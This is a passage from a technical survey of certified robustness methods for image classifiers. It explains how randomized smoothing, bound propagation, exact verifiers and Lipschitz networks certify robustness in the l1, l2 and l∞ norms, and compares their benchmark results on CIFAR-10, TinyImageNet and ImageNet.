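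To show what might be possible, they used 4 million copies per CIFAR-10 image, twenty times as many as in their other experiments on that dataset. Certified accuracy in l∞ was higher than with ordinary Gaussian smoothing, but they describe the gains as small. Their error formula helps to explain why. At 99.9% confidence, the margin of error is about 8% of the largest possible l1 norm when ρ is 0.75, but 96% when ρ is 0.99, so even 4 million copies provide almost no usable information about direction for the images with the largest majorities. A large photograph would need 49 times as many copies for the same relative precision.

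The method helped more in l1, where certified accuracy rose substantially but remained below the results for uniform noise. The improvement in l2 was marginal. All these gains came from networks Cohen and colleagues had already trained, with no change to the noise.

### A second round of votes

Double sampling collects votes under a second noise distribution instead of measuring a gradient. Suppose the winning class's share of the votes, ρ, is 90% under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. The worst base classifier consistent with that share has a flat boundary at an l2 distance of 0.64, and it would return the winning class 82% of the time under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.71. If the winning class gets more than 82% of the votes in the second round, the base classifier can't have this boundary, and the certified radius increases.

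When both rounds use Gaussian noise, the certified region is still a sphere, so the l∞ radius shrinks as d grows unless the l2 radius grows with √d. The l2 radius could grow this fast if the base classifier were known never to err within a large enough distance of the image. In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise lies at a distance close to σ√d from its center. After a shift of l2 length h, the noisy copies lie about √(σ²d + h²) from the original image. If the base classifier is always right up to a distance of σ√(2d), the vote is safe for shifts up to about σ√d. The l∞ radius is then about σ, regardless of image size.

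Votes cannot prove that a classifier never errs. Even if the first round is unanimous and all 100,000 copies in a second round with standard deviation √2 · σ get the same label, the base classifier may have a flat boundary at a distance of 3.81 × √2 · σ, or 5.4σ. No certificate based only on these two rounds can therefore exceed an l2 radius of 5.4σ, which the second round would certify by itself. With σ = 0.5, this is an l∞ radius of 12/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1.8/255 on a large photograph. Excluding a flat boundary at σ√d on CIFAR-10 would require more than 10^300 votes, so a radius that grows in proportion to √d requires an assumption about the base classifier.

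Yang and colleagues cite a method by Dvijotham and colleagues that computes many statistics of the base classifier's outputs and combines them by convex optimisation. It certifies larger radii than methods that use only ρ, but takes 100 times as long.

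## How bound propagation and Lipschitz networks build in a norm

Bound propagation and Lipschitz networks use the network's weights, which contain information about direction that the votes in randomized smoothing lack. They can therefore give l∞ certificates that do not automatically shrink by √d. Most still favour one norm, because they describe the values a network can produce with a fixed shape, such as a box or a ball, that fits some norms better than others.

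### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation stores a range for every neuron, written as a centre c and a half-width r. It begins with the ranges of the input values and updates them layer by layer:

- For a linear layer with weights W and biases b, the new centres are Wc + b and the new half-widths are |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
- For a ReLU, the method applies the ReLU to both ends of the range, so a range from −0.2 to 0.2 becomes 0 to 0.2.

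Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) report in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that interval bound propagation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. They also get tighter bounds at the last layer by subtracting one class's weights from another's and bounding the difference in scores, rather than bounding each score separately. Anything that raises both scores equally then cancels out.

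A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons illustrates the method. The first neuron outputs ReLU(x1 + x2) and the second outputs ReLU(x1 − x2). The winning class's lead is the first output minus the second, minus 0.65. At the input (0.5, 0.5), the neurons output 1 and 0, so the lead is 0.35.

Suppose both inputs can change by up to 0.1, which is an l∞ ball of radius 0.1. Each neuron's range then has a half-width of 0.2, so the first neuron's range is 0.8 to 1.2 and the second's is −0.2 to 0.2, or 0 to 0.2 after the ReLU. The lowest lead these ranges allow is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.65 = −0.05, which is negative, so the method cannot certify the input.

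The true lowest lead is 0.15. The first neuron reaches 0.8 only if x1 falls, and the second reaches 0.2 only if x1 rises, so both cannot happen at once. Interval bounds allow the combination because they treat the neurons as independent. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) describes the method as fitting a new hyper-rectangle, a box with sides parallel to the axes, around the possible values at every layer.

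### Why the box suits l∞

An l∞ ball is a box, so interval bounds start from exactly the right set. The ranges of the first layer's neurons are also exact, because each half-width is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the dual-norm formula for a linear classifier. The method loses precision in later layers, where it adds up effects that would cancel, like those of x1 in the example. If every weight is positive, nothing cancels, and the l∞ bounds on each output are exact at any depth.

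A box is a poor fit for an l2 ball. The smallest box around an l2 ball of radius 0.5 lets every pixel value change by 0.5, or 127.5/255, which is about 16 times the customary l∞ radius of 8/255. Changes of up to 0.5 can turn any valid image into a uniform grey one with every value at 0.5. To be certified over the box, every image would therefore need to get the same class as the grey image. No network could then exceed 10% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes.

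Bound propagation can avoid the box in the first layer by using exact half-widths. Over an lp ball of radius ε, a first-layer neuron with weights w has an exact half-width of ε‖w‖q, where lq is the dual norm of lp. In the two-neuron example, an l2 ball of radius 0.1 gives each neuron a half-width of 0.141 instead of 0.2. This raises the lowest possible lead from −0.05 to 0.067, which is enough for a certificate.

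This recovers only what the first layer would have lost. Suppose the first layer of a network averages the 48 values in each of the 64 patches of a CIFAR-10 image (four by four pixels in three colours), and the second layer averages the 64 results. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the output can change by at most:

| Ball around the image | Intervals from the box | Intervals after an exact first layer | True maximum |
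|---|---|---|---|
| l1, radius 12 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.0039 |
| l2, radius 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.0090 |
| l∞, radius 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

In l2, the box makes the bound 55 times too large. Computing the first layer exactly removes a factor of √48, or 6.9, but a factor of √64, or 8, remains because the second layer's bound is computed as if all 64 patches could each change by the full radius of 0.5 at once. In l1, the remaining factor is 64. In l∞, the bound is exact because the norm limits each pixel separately, so all the patches can change by the full radius at once.

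Trained networks have negative weights, and Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that interval bounds are often loose for arbitrary networks. They found that networks adapt to have tight l∞ bounds if training minimises a loss calculated from the bounds and raises the radius slowly from zero. However, they also point out that earlier work had shown that a network trained with one verification procedure may be easy to verify only with that procedure. Low certified accuracy under another method, or in another norm, may therefore reflect a mismatch between how the network was trained and how it was verified.

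Interval bounds remain central to l∞ training. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that methods using these bounds still give the best results among certified training methods, even though the bounds are loose. One such method, SABR, finds an adversarial example and propagates only a small box around it. The loss therefore doesn't cover the whole ball and cannot certify robustness, so researchers certify the finished network with a separate verifier. Jiang and colleagues adapted this idea to train for l2, where a box around the whole ball would be far too large.

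### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input, so effects can cancel before the method takes a bound. A widely used version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. For a ReLU network, it has four steps:

1. Find a range from l to u for the value that enters each ReLU.
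2. If the range includes zero, enclose the ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins its values at l and u, and the lower line is either zero or the value itself, whichever leaves the smaller area. If the range does not include zero, the ReLU is already a straight line there.
3. Work backwards from the lead to the input, replacing each ReLU by its upper or lower line according to the sign of its weight. This gives a linear function v·x + k that never exceeds the lead inside the ball.
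4. Minimise this function over the ball. By the dual-norm formula, the minimum is v·x0 + k − ε‖v‖q, where x0 is the original input.

In the two-neuron example with an l∞ radius of 0.1, only the second ReLU is uncertain. Its range is −0.2 to 0.2, so its upper line is 0.5 · (x1 − x2 + 0.2). Substituting this line gives

lead ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.5 · (x1 − x2 + 0.2) − 0.65 = 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.75.

At the original input, the right-hand side is 0.25. Changing each input by up to 0.1 can lower it by at most 0.1 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.2, so the lead is at least 0.05 and the input can be certified. Part of the effect of x1 has cancelled, which cannot happen with interval bounds.

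The same calculations for all three norms, each with a radius of 0.1, give these lower bounds on the lead:

| Method | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals from the surrounding box | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Intervals after an exact first layer | 0.15 | 0.067 | −0.05 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.15 | 0.121 | 0.05 |
| True minimum | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The l∞ bounds are the lowest because, at equal radii, the l∞ ball is the largest of the three. With only two inputs, the box around the l2 ball also fits far more tightly than it would for an image.

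The last step of linear relaxation is equally easy in every norm, because a linear function can be minimized exactly over any lp ball and changing the norm changes only the value of q. The second step loses precision because it replaces the ReLUs with lines. At zero, the upper line is too high by u|l|/(u + |l|), an error that grows as the range from l to u widens. It is 0.1 in the l∞ example and 0.071 in the l2 example.

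In a deep network these errors build up. CROWN finds the ranges layer by layer, running the whole procedure for every neuron, so an error in an early range widens all the ranges that depend on it. The ranges also depend on the radius, so CROWN has to try different radii to find the largest one it can certify.

It takes less computation to get the intermediate ranges from interval bounds and use linear relaxation only for the output. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes this combination for l∞. In l2, it can bring back some of the looseness caused by replacing the l2 ball with a box. In the two-neuron example, taking the ranges from the box around the l2 ball lowers the bound on the lead from 0.121 to 0.092, even though the final minimisation is still exact.

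### One network certified in three norms

In 2018 Zhang and colleagues used CROWN to certify the same ReLU networks in all three norms. They averaged the radii over 100 images, each tested against one randomly chosen rival class:

| Network | l1 radius | l2 radius | l∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | 1.88 | 0.228 | 0.0100 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 1.09 | 0.075 | 0.0017 |

On CIFAR-10 the l1 radius is 14.5 times the l2 radius, and the l∞ radius is 0.0225 times the l2 radius. These ratios are close to the 14 and 0.023 expected for a linear classifier whose weights point in a random direction. CROWN's linear bounds do not seem to weight a few pixels much more heavily than the rest, so certifying natively in l∞ brought little benefit. The native l∞ radius is only 25% larger than the 0.00135 obtained by dividing the l2 radius by √3,072.

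The same experiment included Fast-Lip, an earlier method that bounds the local Lipschitz constant, which applies only within the ball around the image. On the CIFAR-10 network, CROWN's radii were about 12 times as large as Fast-Lip's in l1, 18 times in l2 and 21 times in l∞. Since the network and images were the same, Fast-Lip's greater disadvantage in l∞ comes from the proof method. CROWN's radii were 26% larger in every norm than those of Fast-Lin, a simpler form of linear relaxation.

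### Exact verifiers

An exact verifier describes the network without replacing ReLUs by approximations. In mixed-integer programming, each uncertain ReLU receives a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. Once these variables have values, everything in the network is linear. The program must also describe the ball of allowed changes δ, and here the norms differ:

- For l∞, it requires −ε ≤ δi ≤ ε for every input value, which takes 2d linear inequalities.
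- For l1, it adds a variable ti for each input value and requires −ti ≤ δi ≤ ti and t1 + … + td ≤ ε. That takes 2d + 1 linear inequalities.
- For l2, it requires δ1² + … + δd² ≤ ε², which is a quadratic inequality.

A finite list of linear inequalities can describe the l1 and l∞ balls exactly because they have flat faces, but it can only approximate the round l2 ball. A verifier for l2 therefore needs a solver that handles quadratic constraints, or it must enclose the ball in a flat-faced shape and lose some precision. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) calls the relaxed problem over an lp ball "LP-alike", meaning that it resembles a linear program. The term fits the l2 case because the ball is the only nonlinear part left once lines replace the ReLUs.

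Branch and bound avoids the quadratic program by splitting an uncertain ReLU into two cases, on and off, and bounding each case by linear relaxation, which works in any norm. In the two-neuron example, one split is enough. With the second ReLU off, the lead is x1 + x2 − 0.65, which is at least 0.209 over the l2 ball of radius 0.1. With it on, the lead is 2x2 − 0.65, which is at least 0.15. The true minimum is the smaller value, 0.15. Only one type of exact verifier therefore requires a quadratic constraint.

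The number of uncertain ReLUs is a bigger obstacle than the norm, because each one can double the number of cases. Gowal and colleagues gave a mixed-integer solver ten minutes per image and switched to a linear relaxation when it ran out of time. They counted an image as vulnerable if neither method could settle it, so even their figures from an exact solver may understate robustness. Kaulen and colleagues report that, despite considerable progress, difficult cases often still can't be solved with a reasonable amount of computation.

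### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

A Lipschitz network needs no ranges for individual neurons. Suppose a change of length ‖δ‖p moves the vector of class scores by at most L‖δ‖p, measured in the same norm, and the winning class leads by a margin m. The rival catches up most cheaply if the winner's score falls by m/2 and the rival's rises by m/2. This moves the scores by 2^(1/p) · m/2, so the input must change by at least

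certified lp radius = 2^(1/p) · m / (2L).

For a Lipschitz constant L = 1 and margin m, the certified radius is m in l1, 0.71m in l2 and 0.5m in l∞. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows that the margin and Lipschitz constant alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. This product can far exceed the network's actual constant, because the changes one layer magnifies most may not be those the next layer magnifies. Most l2 designs are therefore meant to give every layer a constant of 1 without shrinking any change more than necessary.

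Orthogonal matrices do this exactly. Such a matrix satisfies WᵀW = I, so

‖Wδ‖2² = δᵀWᵀWδ = δᵀδ = ‖δ‖2².

An orthogonal layer can rotate or reflect a change to its input but keeps the change's l2 length the same. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs must map some changes to zero, but if its weight matrix W satisfies WWᵀ = I, it never lengthens any. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to keep matrices orthogonal during training. The Cayley transform computes an orthogonal matrix directly from a matrix B with Bᵀ = −B, as (I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹, although it cannot produce every orthogonal matrix. Björck's method starts from an ordinary matrix and repeatedly adjusts it towards an orthogonal one.

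The activation function also affects the margin. ReLU makes it smaller than it could be by erasing changes to negative values. MaxMin, a common replacement, avoids this because it only reorders the values, putting the larger of each pair first.

### Why orthogonal layers do not preserve l∞ distances

Rotating the vector of pixel values in a two-pixel image by 45 degrees turns the change (0.1, 0.1) into (0.141, 0). The l2 length is still 0.141, but the l∞ length grows from 0.1 to 0.141. With d inputs, an orthogonal matrix whose entries are all ±1/√d can turn a change of ε in every input into a change of ε√d in a single output.

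An orthogonal layer can therefore have an l∞ constant as high as √d. Multiplying these constants together could shrink the certified radius by a factor of √d per layer. It is better to calculate the l2 radius first and divide it by √d once. As with Gaussian smoothing, this conversion is tight for a boundary like classifier A's but gives a radius √d times too small for one like classifier B's.

An alternative is to build l∞ into the network by requiring the absolute values of each neuron's weights to sum to at most 1. No neuron's input can then change by more than the largest change in the previous layer. If the activation functions never magnify a change, the whole network has an l∞ Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and gives l∞ certificates without conversion from another norm. In practice, the certified radii were very small.

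### What ordinary Lipschitz networks cannot represent

In 2022 Zhang and colleagues proved that the weight limit itself restricts these networks. They considered inputs with d values, each 0 or 1, and a labeling rule that depends only on how many values are 1. Any two different inputs are at l∞ distance 1, so a classifier that picks the nearest training example can have a certified radius of 1/2. But for every such rule that uses both labels, there is a dataset on which no ordinary l∞ Lipschitz network can certify all inputs at a radius above 1/(2d).

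The logical OR shows why. The label is 0 for the all-black image and 1 if any pixel is white. Compare the black image with each of the d images that contain one white pixel:

1. A first-layer neuron changes by at most the absolute weight of the white pixel. Its absolute weights sum to at most 1, so its changes over all d comparisons also sum to at most 1.
2. The same limit passes to the next layer, because each neuron there takes a weighted sum of such changes, again with absolute weights that sum to at most 1. It therefore holds for the class scores, whatever the depth or width of the network.
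3. With two scores, the changes sum to at most 2 over the d comparisons. In at least one comparison, they sum to at most 2/d.
4. The two images in that comparison have different labels, so their margins together cannot exceed 2/d. One of the margins is at most 1/d, and the certified radius is half of that.

For d = 3,072 input values, 1/(2d) is 0.00016, or 0.04 of a brightness step. Other researchers had attributed the weakness of these networks to activation functions such as the ReLU. The proof holds for any activation that never magnifies a change, so replacing the ReLU is not enough.

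Order statistics, such as the largest, the smallest or the k-th largest of d values, have an l∞ Lipschitz constant of 1. But a related theorem shows that every ordinary l∞ Lipschitz network approximates them with an error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) at some input with values between 0 and 1. A constant output of 1/2 has a maximum error of 1/2, so for large d the best such network is hardly better than a constant.

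The first theorem limits the certificate, but not necessarily the classifier's robustness. Suppose a network subtracts 0.5 from every pixel value, applies a ReLU, averages the results and outputs 1 if the average exceeds 0.01/d. This network obeys the weight limit and computes OR correctly. Its true l∞ distance is at least 0.49 for the black image and for every image with one white pixel, and interval bounds can certify any smaller radius. However, the margins are below 1/d, so the Lipschitz certificate is below 1/(2d). The Lipschitz constant of 1 reflects how fast the score can change when all the pixels are bright, but near the black image and the images with one white pixel, it can change only 1/d times as fast.

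### Distance neurons and sorting

An l∞-distance net replaces weighted sums by distances. Each neuron stores a vector w and a bias b and computes

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b.

By the triangle inequality, changing the input by δ changes the l∞ distance between the input and a stored vector by at most ‖δ‖∞. Every layer therefore has an l∞ Lipschitz constant of 1 without any limit on the stored vectors, and half the margin is a certified l∞ radius.

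Such a neuron can compute a maximum. If every stored value and the bias equal −c, for a large enough c, the output is the largest input. When the inputs are 0s and 1s, this is the logical OR. Two layers can represent any Boolean function and any order statistic, although some of these, including the median, may need exponentially many neurons in two layers.

In their 2021 paper on these networks, Zhang and colleagues prove that two layers can also certify a whole training set. If images of different classes are always more than 2r apart in l∞, a network with one hidden neuron per training image certifies all of them at radius r. CIFAR-10 meets this condition with r = 0.106, more than three times the customary radius. By contrast, Matthew Mirman and colleagues had shown that interval bounds cannot certify every point in a certain three-point dataset for any conventional network. Zhang and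 colleagues' network stores the training images and compares new ones with them, so the theorem implies nothing about accuracy on unseen images.

Training these networks is difficult because an l∞ distance usually depends on only one input value at a time, so the others receive no gradient. The usual remedy is to train with lp distances, starting at about p = 8 and raising p to about 1,000. An lp-distance layer with d inputs can have an l∞ Lipschitz constant of d^(1/p) (√d at p = 2). For a six-layer network with 5,120 neurons per layer, the product of the layers' constants can reach about 600 at p = 8, but only about 1.05 at p = 1,000. Half the margin is therefore not a valid certified radius early in training. With the original training method, only 1.62% of CIFAR-10 training images reached the margin set by the loss function. Zhang and colleagues improved on this method by starting with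 a loss that does not depend on the Lipschitz constant and shifting to a margin-based loss as p grew.

Sorting is another way around the limit. If no value in a list changes by more than ε, the k-th largest cannot change by more than ε either, so sorting has an l∞ Lipschitz constant of 1. MaxMin sorts only pairs, which is not enough in a shallow network. A theorem in the 2022 paper shows that, for every k, a four-layer MaxMin network with 784 inputs (the MNIST size) must be off by at least 0.495 somewhere when approximating the k-th largest input. Earlier l∞ networks of this type had at most four layers.

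Zhang and colleagues propose SortNet in the same paper. Each SortNet neuron adds a separate bias to each input, applies an activation function, sorts the results from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum. The absolute values of the weights again sum to at most 1. If the activation is the absolute value and all the weight is on the largest result, the neuron is an l∞-distance neuron. With other weights, it can also use the remaining results.

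Sorting thousands of values for every neuron would make training slow. SortNet therefore uses the weights 1 − ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, for some ρ between 0 and 1. For non-negative values, the weighted sum then equals the average of the largest remaining value when each value is dropped independently with probability ρ. The k-th largest value is the largest remaining when it is kept and the k − 1 larger ones are dropped, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1), the same as its weight. During training, a random mask and a maximum can therefore replace the sort.

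### Where each method loses precision

A certificate can be inexact even in the norm that its method fits. Interval bounds ignore cancellation even in l∞, and a Lipschitz certificate is the best possible only if nothing is known beyond the margin and the Lipschitz constant. The table lists the norm that each method fits and the step that loses precision in the other norms.

| Method | Norm it fits | Loss in other norms |
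|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | l∞: the first layer is exact, and so are later layers if no effects cancel | In l1 and l2, the surrounding box; after an exact first layer, the assumption that an attacker can spend the full radius on every neuron |
| Linear relaxation | None in particular: the last step is exact in all three | The lines that replace uncertain ReLUs, in every norm; in l1 and l2 also the box, if it supplies the intermediate ranges |
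| Mixed-integer verifiers | l1 and l∞: linear inequalities describe the ball exactly | In l2, any approximation of the round ball by flat faces; with a quadratic constraint, the cost is computing time |
| Orthogonal Lipschitz networks | l2: the layers preserve length | Conversion at the input: it divides the radius by √d in l∞ and leaves it unchanged in l1, where the true distance may be up to √d times as large |
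| l∞-distance nets and SortNet | l∞: every layer has a constant of 1 | Conversion at the input: it leaves the radius unchanged, but the true distance may be up to √d times as large in l2 and d times in l1 |

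## Which methods lead in each norm

Methods built for l∞ have the best l∞ scores, but which one leads depends on the radius. Ordinary ReLU networks trained with both attacks and interval bounds lead at small radii, while SortNet, the Lipschitz network that sorts its inputs, leads at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. For l2, De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, considers Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing very effective. For l1, the strongest certificates covered so far come from smoothing.

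*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports the highest score at 2/255, for the training method AD-CERT. On TinyImageNet (64-by-64-pixel colour photographs in 200 classes), the highest score is for MTL-IBP, an older method that Kaulen and colleagues retuned.

The l∞ rows below give the best scores in comparisons from 2026. The l2 and l1 rows date from 2019 to 2022, so they give only lower bounds on the best published accuracy today, which may be much higher. Dashes mark missing scores.

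| Norm and radius | Test set | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Extra data | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞, 2/255 | CIFAR-10 | AD-CERT, 2026 | 79.21% | 65.08% | None | Deterministic |
| l∞, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | SortNet, 2022 | 54.84% | 40.39% | None | Deterministic |
| l∞, 1/255 | TinyImageNet | MTL-IBP, retuned 2026 | 39.75% | 30.67% | None | Deterministic |
| l2, 36/255 | CIFAR-10 | Gaussian smoothing, 2020 | 78.8% | at least 62.6% | — | Probabilistic |
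| l2, 1.74 | CIFAR-10 | Gaussian smoothing, 2020 | 52.3% | at least 25.2% | — | Probabilistic |
| l2, 36/255 and 0.5 | ImageNet | Gaussian smoothing, 2019 | 67% | at least 49% | — | Probabilistic |
| l2, 1 | ImageNet | Leaderboard entry, 2022 | — | at least 45% | — | — |
| l2, 3 | ImageNet | Gaussian smoothing, 2019 | 44% | at least 12% | — | Probabilistic |
| l1, 0.5 / 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | CIFAR-10 | Deterministic splitting, 2021 | — | at least 72.3 / 63.1 / 51.3 / 42.7 / 36.5% | — | Deterministic |
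| l1, 0.5 / 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | ImageNet | Uniform noise, 2020 | — | at least 60 / 55 / 48 / 43 / 39% | — | Probabilistic |

The floors at l2 radius 36/255, or 0.14, are especially low because they reuse certificates for larger radii, 0.43 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on ImageNet, which also hold at 0.14. Papers on Lipschitz networks usually report results at 36/255, but the table has no deterministic l2 scores, so it can't show whether Lipschitz networks or smoothing now lead in l2. In l1, later methods improve the certificates by using the limits on pixel values. The much higher l1 figures from 2026 are estimates rather than certificates.

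### Why the l∞ leader changes with the radius

MTL-IBP trains a network on a weighted sum of the loss on an attacked image, which underestimates the worst-case loss, and a loss computed from interval bounds, which overestimates it. Giving the interval bounds less weight makes the network more accurate but eventually too hard to verify.

AD-CERT changes the first loss and keeps the interval loss. It trains a teacher network on attacked images, then trains a student network of the same design to reproduce, from an attacked image, the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the unaltered one. These probabilities give the student a finite target, whereas the usual loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows.

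After training, a verifier uses linear relaxation and branch and bound, which splits uncertain ReLUs into cases. In results that Kaulen and colleagues collected for MTL-IBP networks from 2024, splitting helped much more at the smaller radius. At 2/255, linear relaxation alone gave a certified accuracy of 51.35%, and a complete verifier raised it to 63.24%. At 8/255, the complete verifier raised it only from 34.64% to 35.44%.

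Networks trained for small radii can have loose bounds, because the verifier makes up for much of the looseness. A larger radius leaves more ReLUs uncertain, so training has to keep the bounds tight from the start, which lowers accuracy. This explains why newer methods have gained so much more at 2/255 than at 8/255. At 2/255, the best result for plain interval training is 55.99%, and AD-CERT is nine points higher. At 8/255, plain interval training reaches 35.35% after retuning, and AD-CERT reaches only 35.84%.

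At 8/255, AD-CERT's network classifies 36.69% of images correctly under attack, so a perfect verifier could raise its certified accuracy by at most 0.85 points. SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39% is higher than AD-CERT's accuracy under attack, so SortNet is more robust at this radius and its lead cannot come from a tighter proof alone.

De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius, but the evidence covers only ReLU networks that current verifiers can certify. AD-CERT's teacher for 8/255 is a ReLU network that labels 73.55% of unaltered images correctly and 41.99% under attack, yet the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. De Palma tried 500 images with a similar teacher and also certified none. These two networks may be as robust as SortNet or far less so.

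SortNet falls behind at small radii because its clean accuracy is lower. When trained for 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it reaches 67.72%, against 79.21% for AD-CERT. On TinyImageNet, its clean accuracy is 25.69%, which is below the certified accuracy of the retuned MTL-IBP network, so a better certificate for SortNet could not close the gap. Both methods certify natively in l∞, so the norm doesn't explain the gap.

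### Smoothing in l∞: a reversal by radius

Smoothing once led in l∞ at the smallest radius while trailing far behind at larger ones. The converted CIFAR-10 scores that Zhang and colleagues collected in 2021 show this when set against their l∞-distance nets at all three radii:

| l∞ radius | l2 radius needed | Smoothing, clean | Smoothing, certified | l∞-distance net, clean | l∞-distance net, certified |
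|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 78.8% | 62.6% | 60.61% | 54.12% |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 52.3% | 25.2% | 54.30% | 40.06% |
| 16/255 | 3.48 | — | 10% | 48.50% | 29.04% |

At 2/255 the l∞-distance net's clean accuracy was below smoothing's certified accuracy, so no certificate could have put it ahead. It did certify a larger share of the images it labelled correctly, 89% compared with 79% for smoothing. The network was fully connected, so it had no convolutions to make use of an image's layout, and Zhang and colleagues say that a better architecture might improve it. They also point out that when the radius is tiny, a Lipschitz design gains little from its guarantee but is still hard to train.

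At 8/255 the two classifiers were about equally accurate, but the net certified 74% of the images it classified correctly and smoothing certified only 48%. The gap must therefore come from how robust the classifiers were or from how much of that robustness each method could prove.

The noise that smoothing needs explains much of the reversal. With 100,000 votes, smoothing can certify an l2 radius of at most 3.81σ, so σ must be at least 0.11 to certify an l∞ radius of 2/255, 0.46 for 8/255 and 0.91 for 16/255. The median CIFAR-10 image in Kumar and colleagues' experiments lost its certificate between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1. An l∞ radius of 8/255 was therefore close to the limit for a typical image, and 16/255 was probably beyond it.

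Deterministic methods have since passed the smoothing score at 2/255 too. The small-box method SABR reached 62.84% in 2023, and AD-CERT is now 2.5 points above the smoothing score. At 8/255 the record has barely improved, with SortNet only 0.33 points ahead of the l∞-distance net from 2021.

The comparison also has to account for running time. Branch and bound, like smoothing, can be slow. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their selected MTL-IBP networks for 2/255. Cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours without changing the ranking of the best networks. SortNet and l∞-distance nets, by contrast, need only one run of the network per image.

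### What a diffusion denoiser can change

Newer smoothing systems often include a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise from images. The diffusion model cleans each noisy copy, then an ordinary classifier labels it, and each label counts as one vote. The proof still applies because it holds for any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

A good denoiser raises the label probability ρ at a given σ, which increases the certified l2 radius. The denoiser and the classifier can both be large and pretrained on more data than the benchmark provides. When such a system beats a small network trained only on CIFAR-10, its size and extra training data may explain the lead better than the norm does.

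The denoiser doesn't change the conversion to l∞, which still divides the l2 radius by √d. To overtake the deterministic methods in the table, a smoothing system would need:

- more than 65.08% at l2 radius 0.43 on CIFAR-10, to lead at l∞ radius 2/255
- more than 40.39% at l2 radius 1.74 on CIFAR-10, to lead at 8/255
- more than 30.67% at l2 radius 0.43 on TinyImageNet, to lead at 1/255

The first and third l2 radii are the same because a TinyImageNet image has four times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, which offsets the halved l∞ radius.

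To catch up, smoothing would have to improve on its 2020 scores by only 2.5 points at 2/255 but by 15 points at 8/255. A strong denoiser could plausibly close the 2.5-point gap, and may already have done so. Melis and colleagues include no smoothing in their main comparison, so AD-CERT's first place at 2/255 holds only among deterministic methods. SortNet's lead at 8/255 is much safer. On a full-size photograph of 150,528 values, certifying 8/255 would take a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white, which would leave a denoiser little fine detail to recover.

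### How much tuning, data and size explain

The leading ReLU methods are so close that tuning can change their order. Kaulen and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points across three random seeds and treat smaller differences as insignificant. In its own comparison, AD-CERT leads its closest ReLU competitor, De Palma's CC-Dist, by 0.48 points at 2/255 and 0.32 at 8/255. CC-Dist has higher clean accuracy at 2/255, 81.55% against 79.21%, so a user who cares about both clean and certified accuracy might prefer it there.

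CC-Dist also learns from a teacher, but the student copies the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities. De Palma compared it with CC-IBP, the same method without the teacher, and trained each network six times. The average certified accuracies were:

| Test set and l∞ radius | Without teacher | With teacher |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 63.51% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.89% | 35.05% |
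| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | 13.56% | 14.12% |

The teacher adds about half a point to one point at the small radii, where the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. It makes no measurable difference at 8/255, where they do.

Melis and colleagues also tested the two teacher-based methods with the same teacher, software and settings. At 2/255, AD-CERT reached 65.20% and CC-Dist 59.80%. But the settings had been chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist averaged 64.43% in De Palma's own experiments, so most of the 5.4-point gap probably comes from the settings and the teacher. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning of CC-Dist could reduce the gap.

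Tuning made an even clearer difference on TinyImageNet. MTL-IBP had scored 27.73% in an earlier benchmark, below AD-CERT's 28.19%. Kaulen and colleagues then searched 300 combinations of settings and raised its score to 30.67%, without changing the method or the network design.

They chose the settings by performance on the test images, a common practice in this field that they call problematic. When they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with separate validation images, the results were consistently worse at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. Taking the validation images out of the training set may have caused some of that drop. They didn't repeat the search on TinyImageNet, so the 30.67% is probably somewhat too high, by an unknown amount.

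For l∞-distance nets, a better training loss raised certified accuracy more than most changes of method did. Zhang and colleagues kept the architecture of an earlier paper but changed the loss, which raised certified accuracy from 33.30% to 40.06% at 8/255 and from 19.28% to 29.04% at 16/255.

Extra data could raise the record at 8/255 again. De Palma cites 2024 work by Altstidl and colleagues showing that Lipschitz networks benefit from extra images from a generative model. SortNet scored 40.39% without such images, so the best published result with them may be higher.

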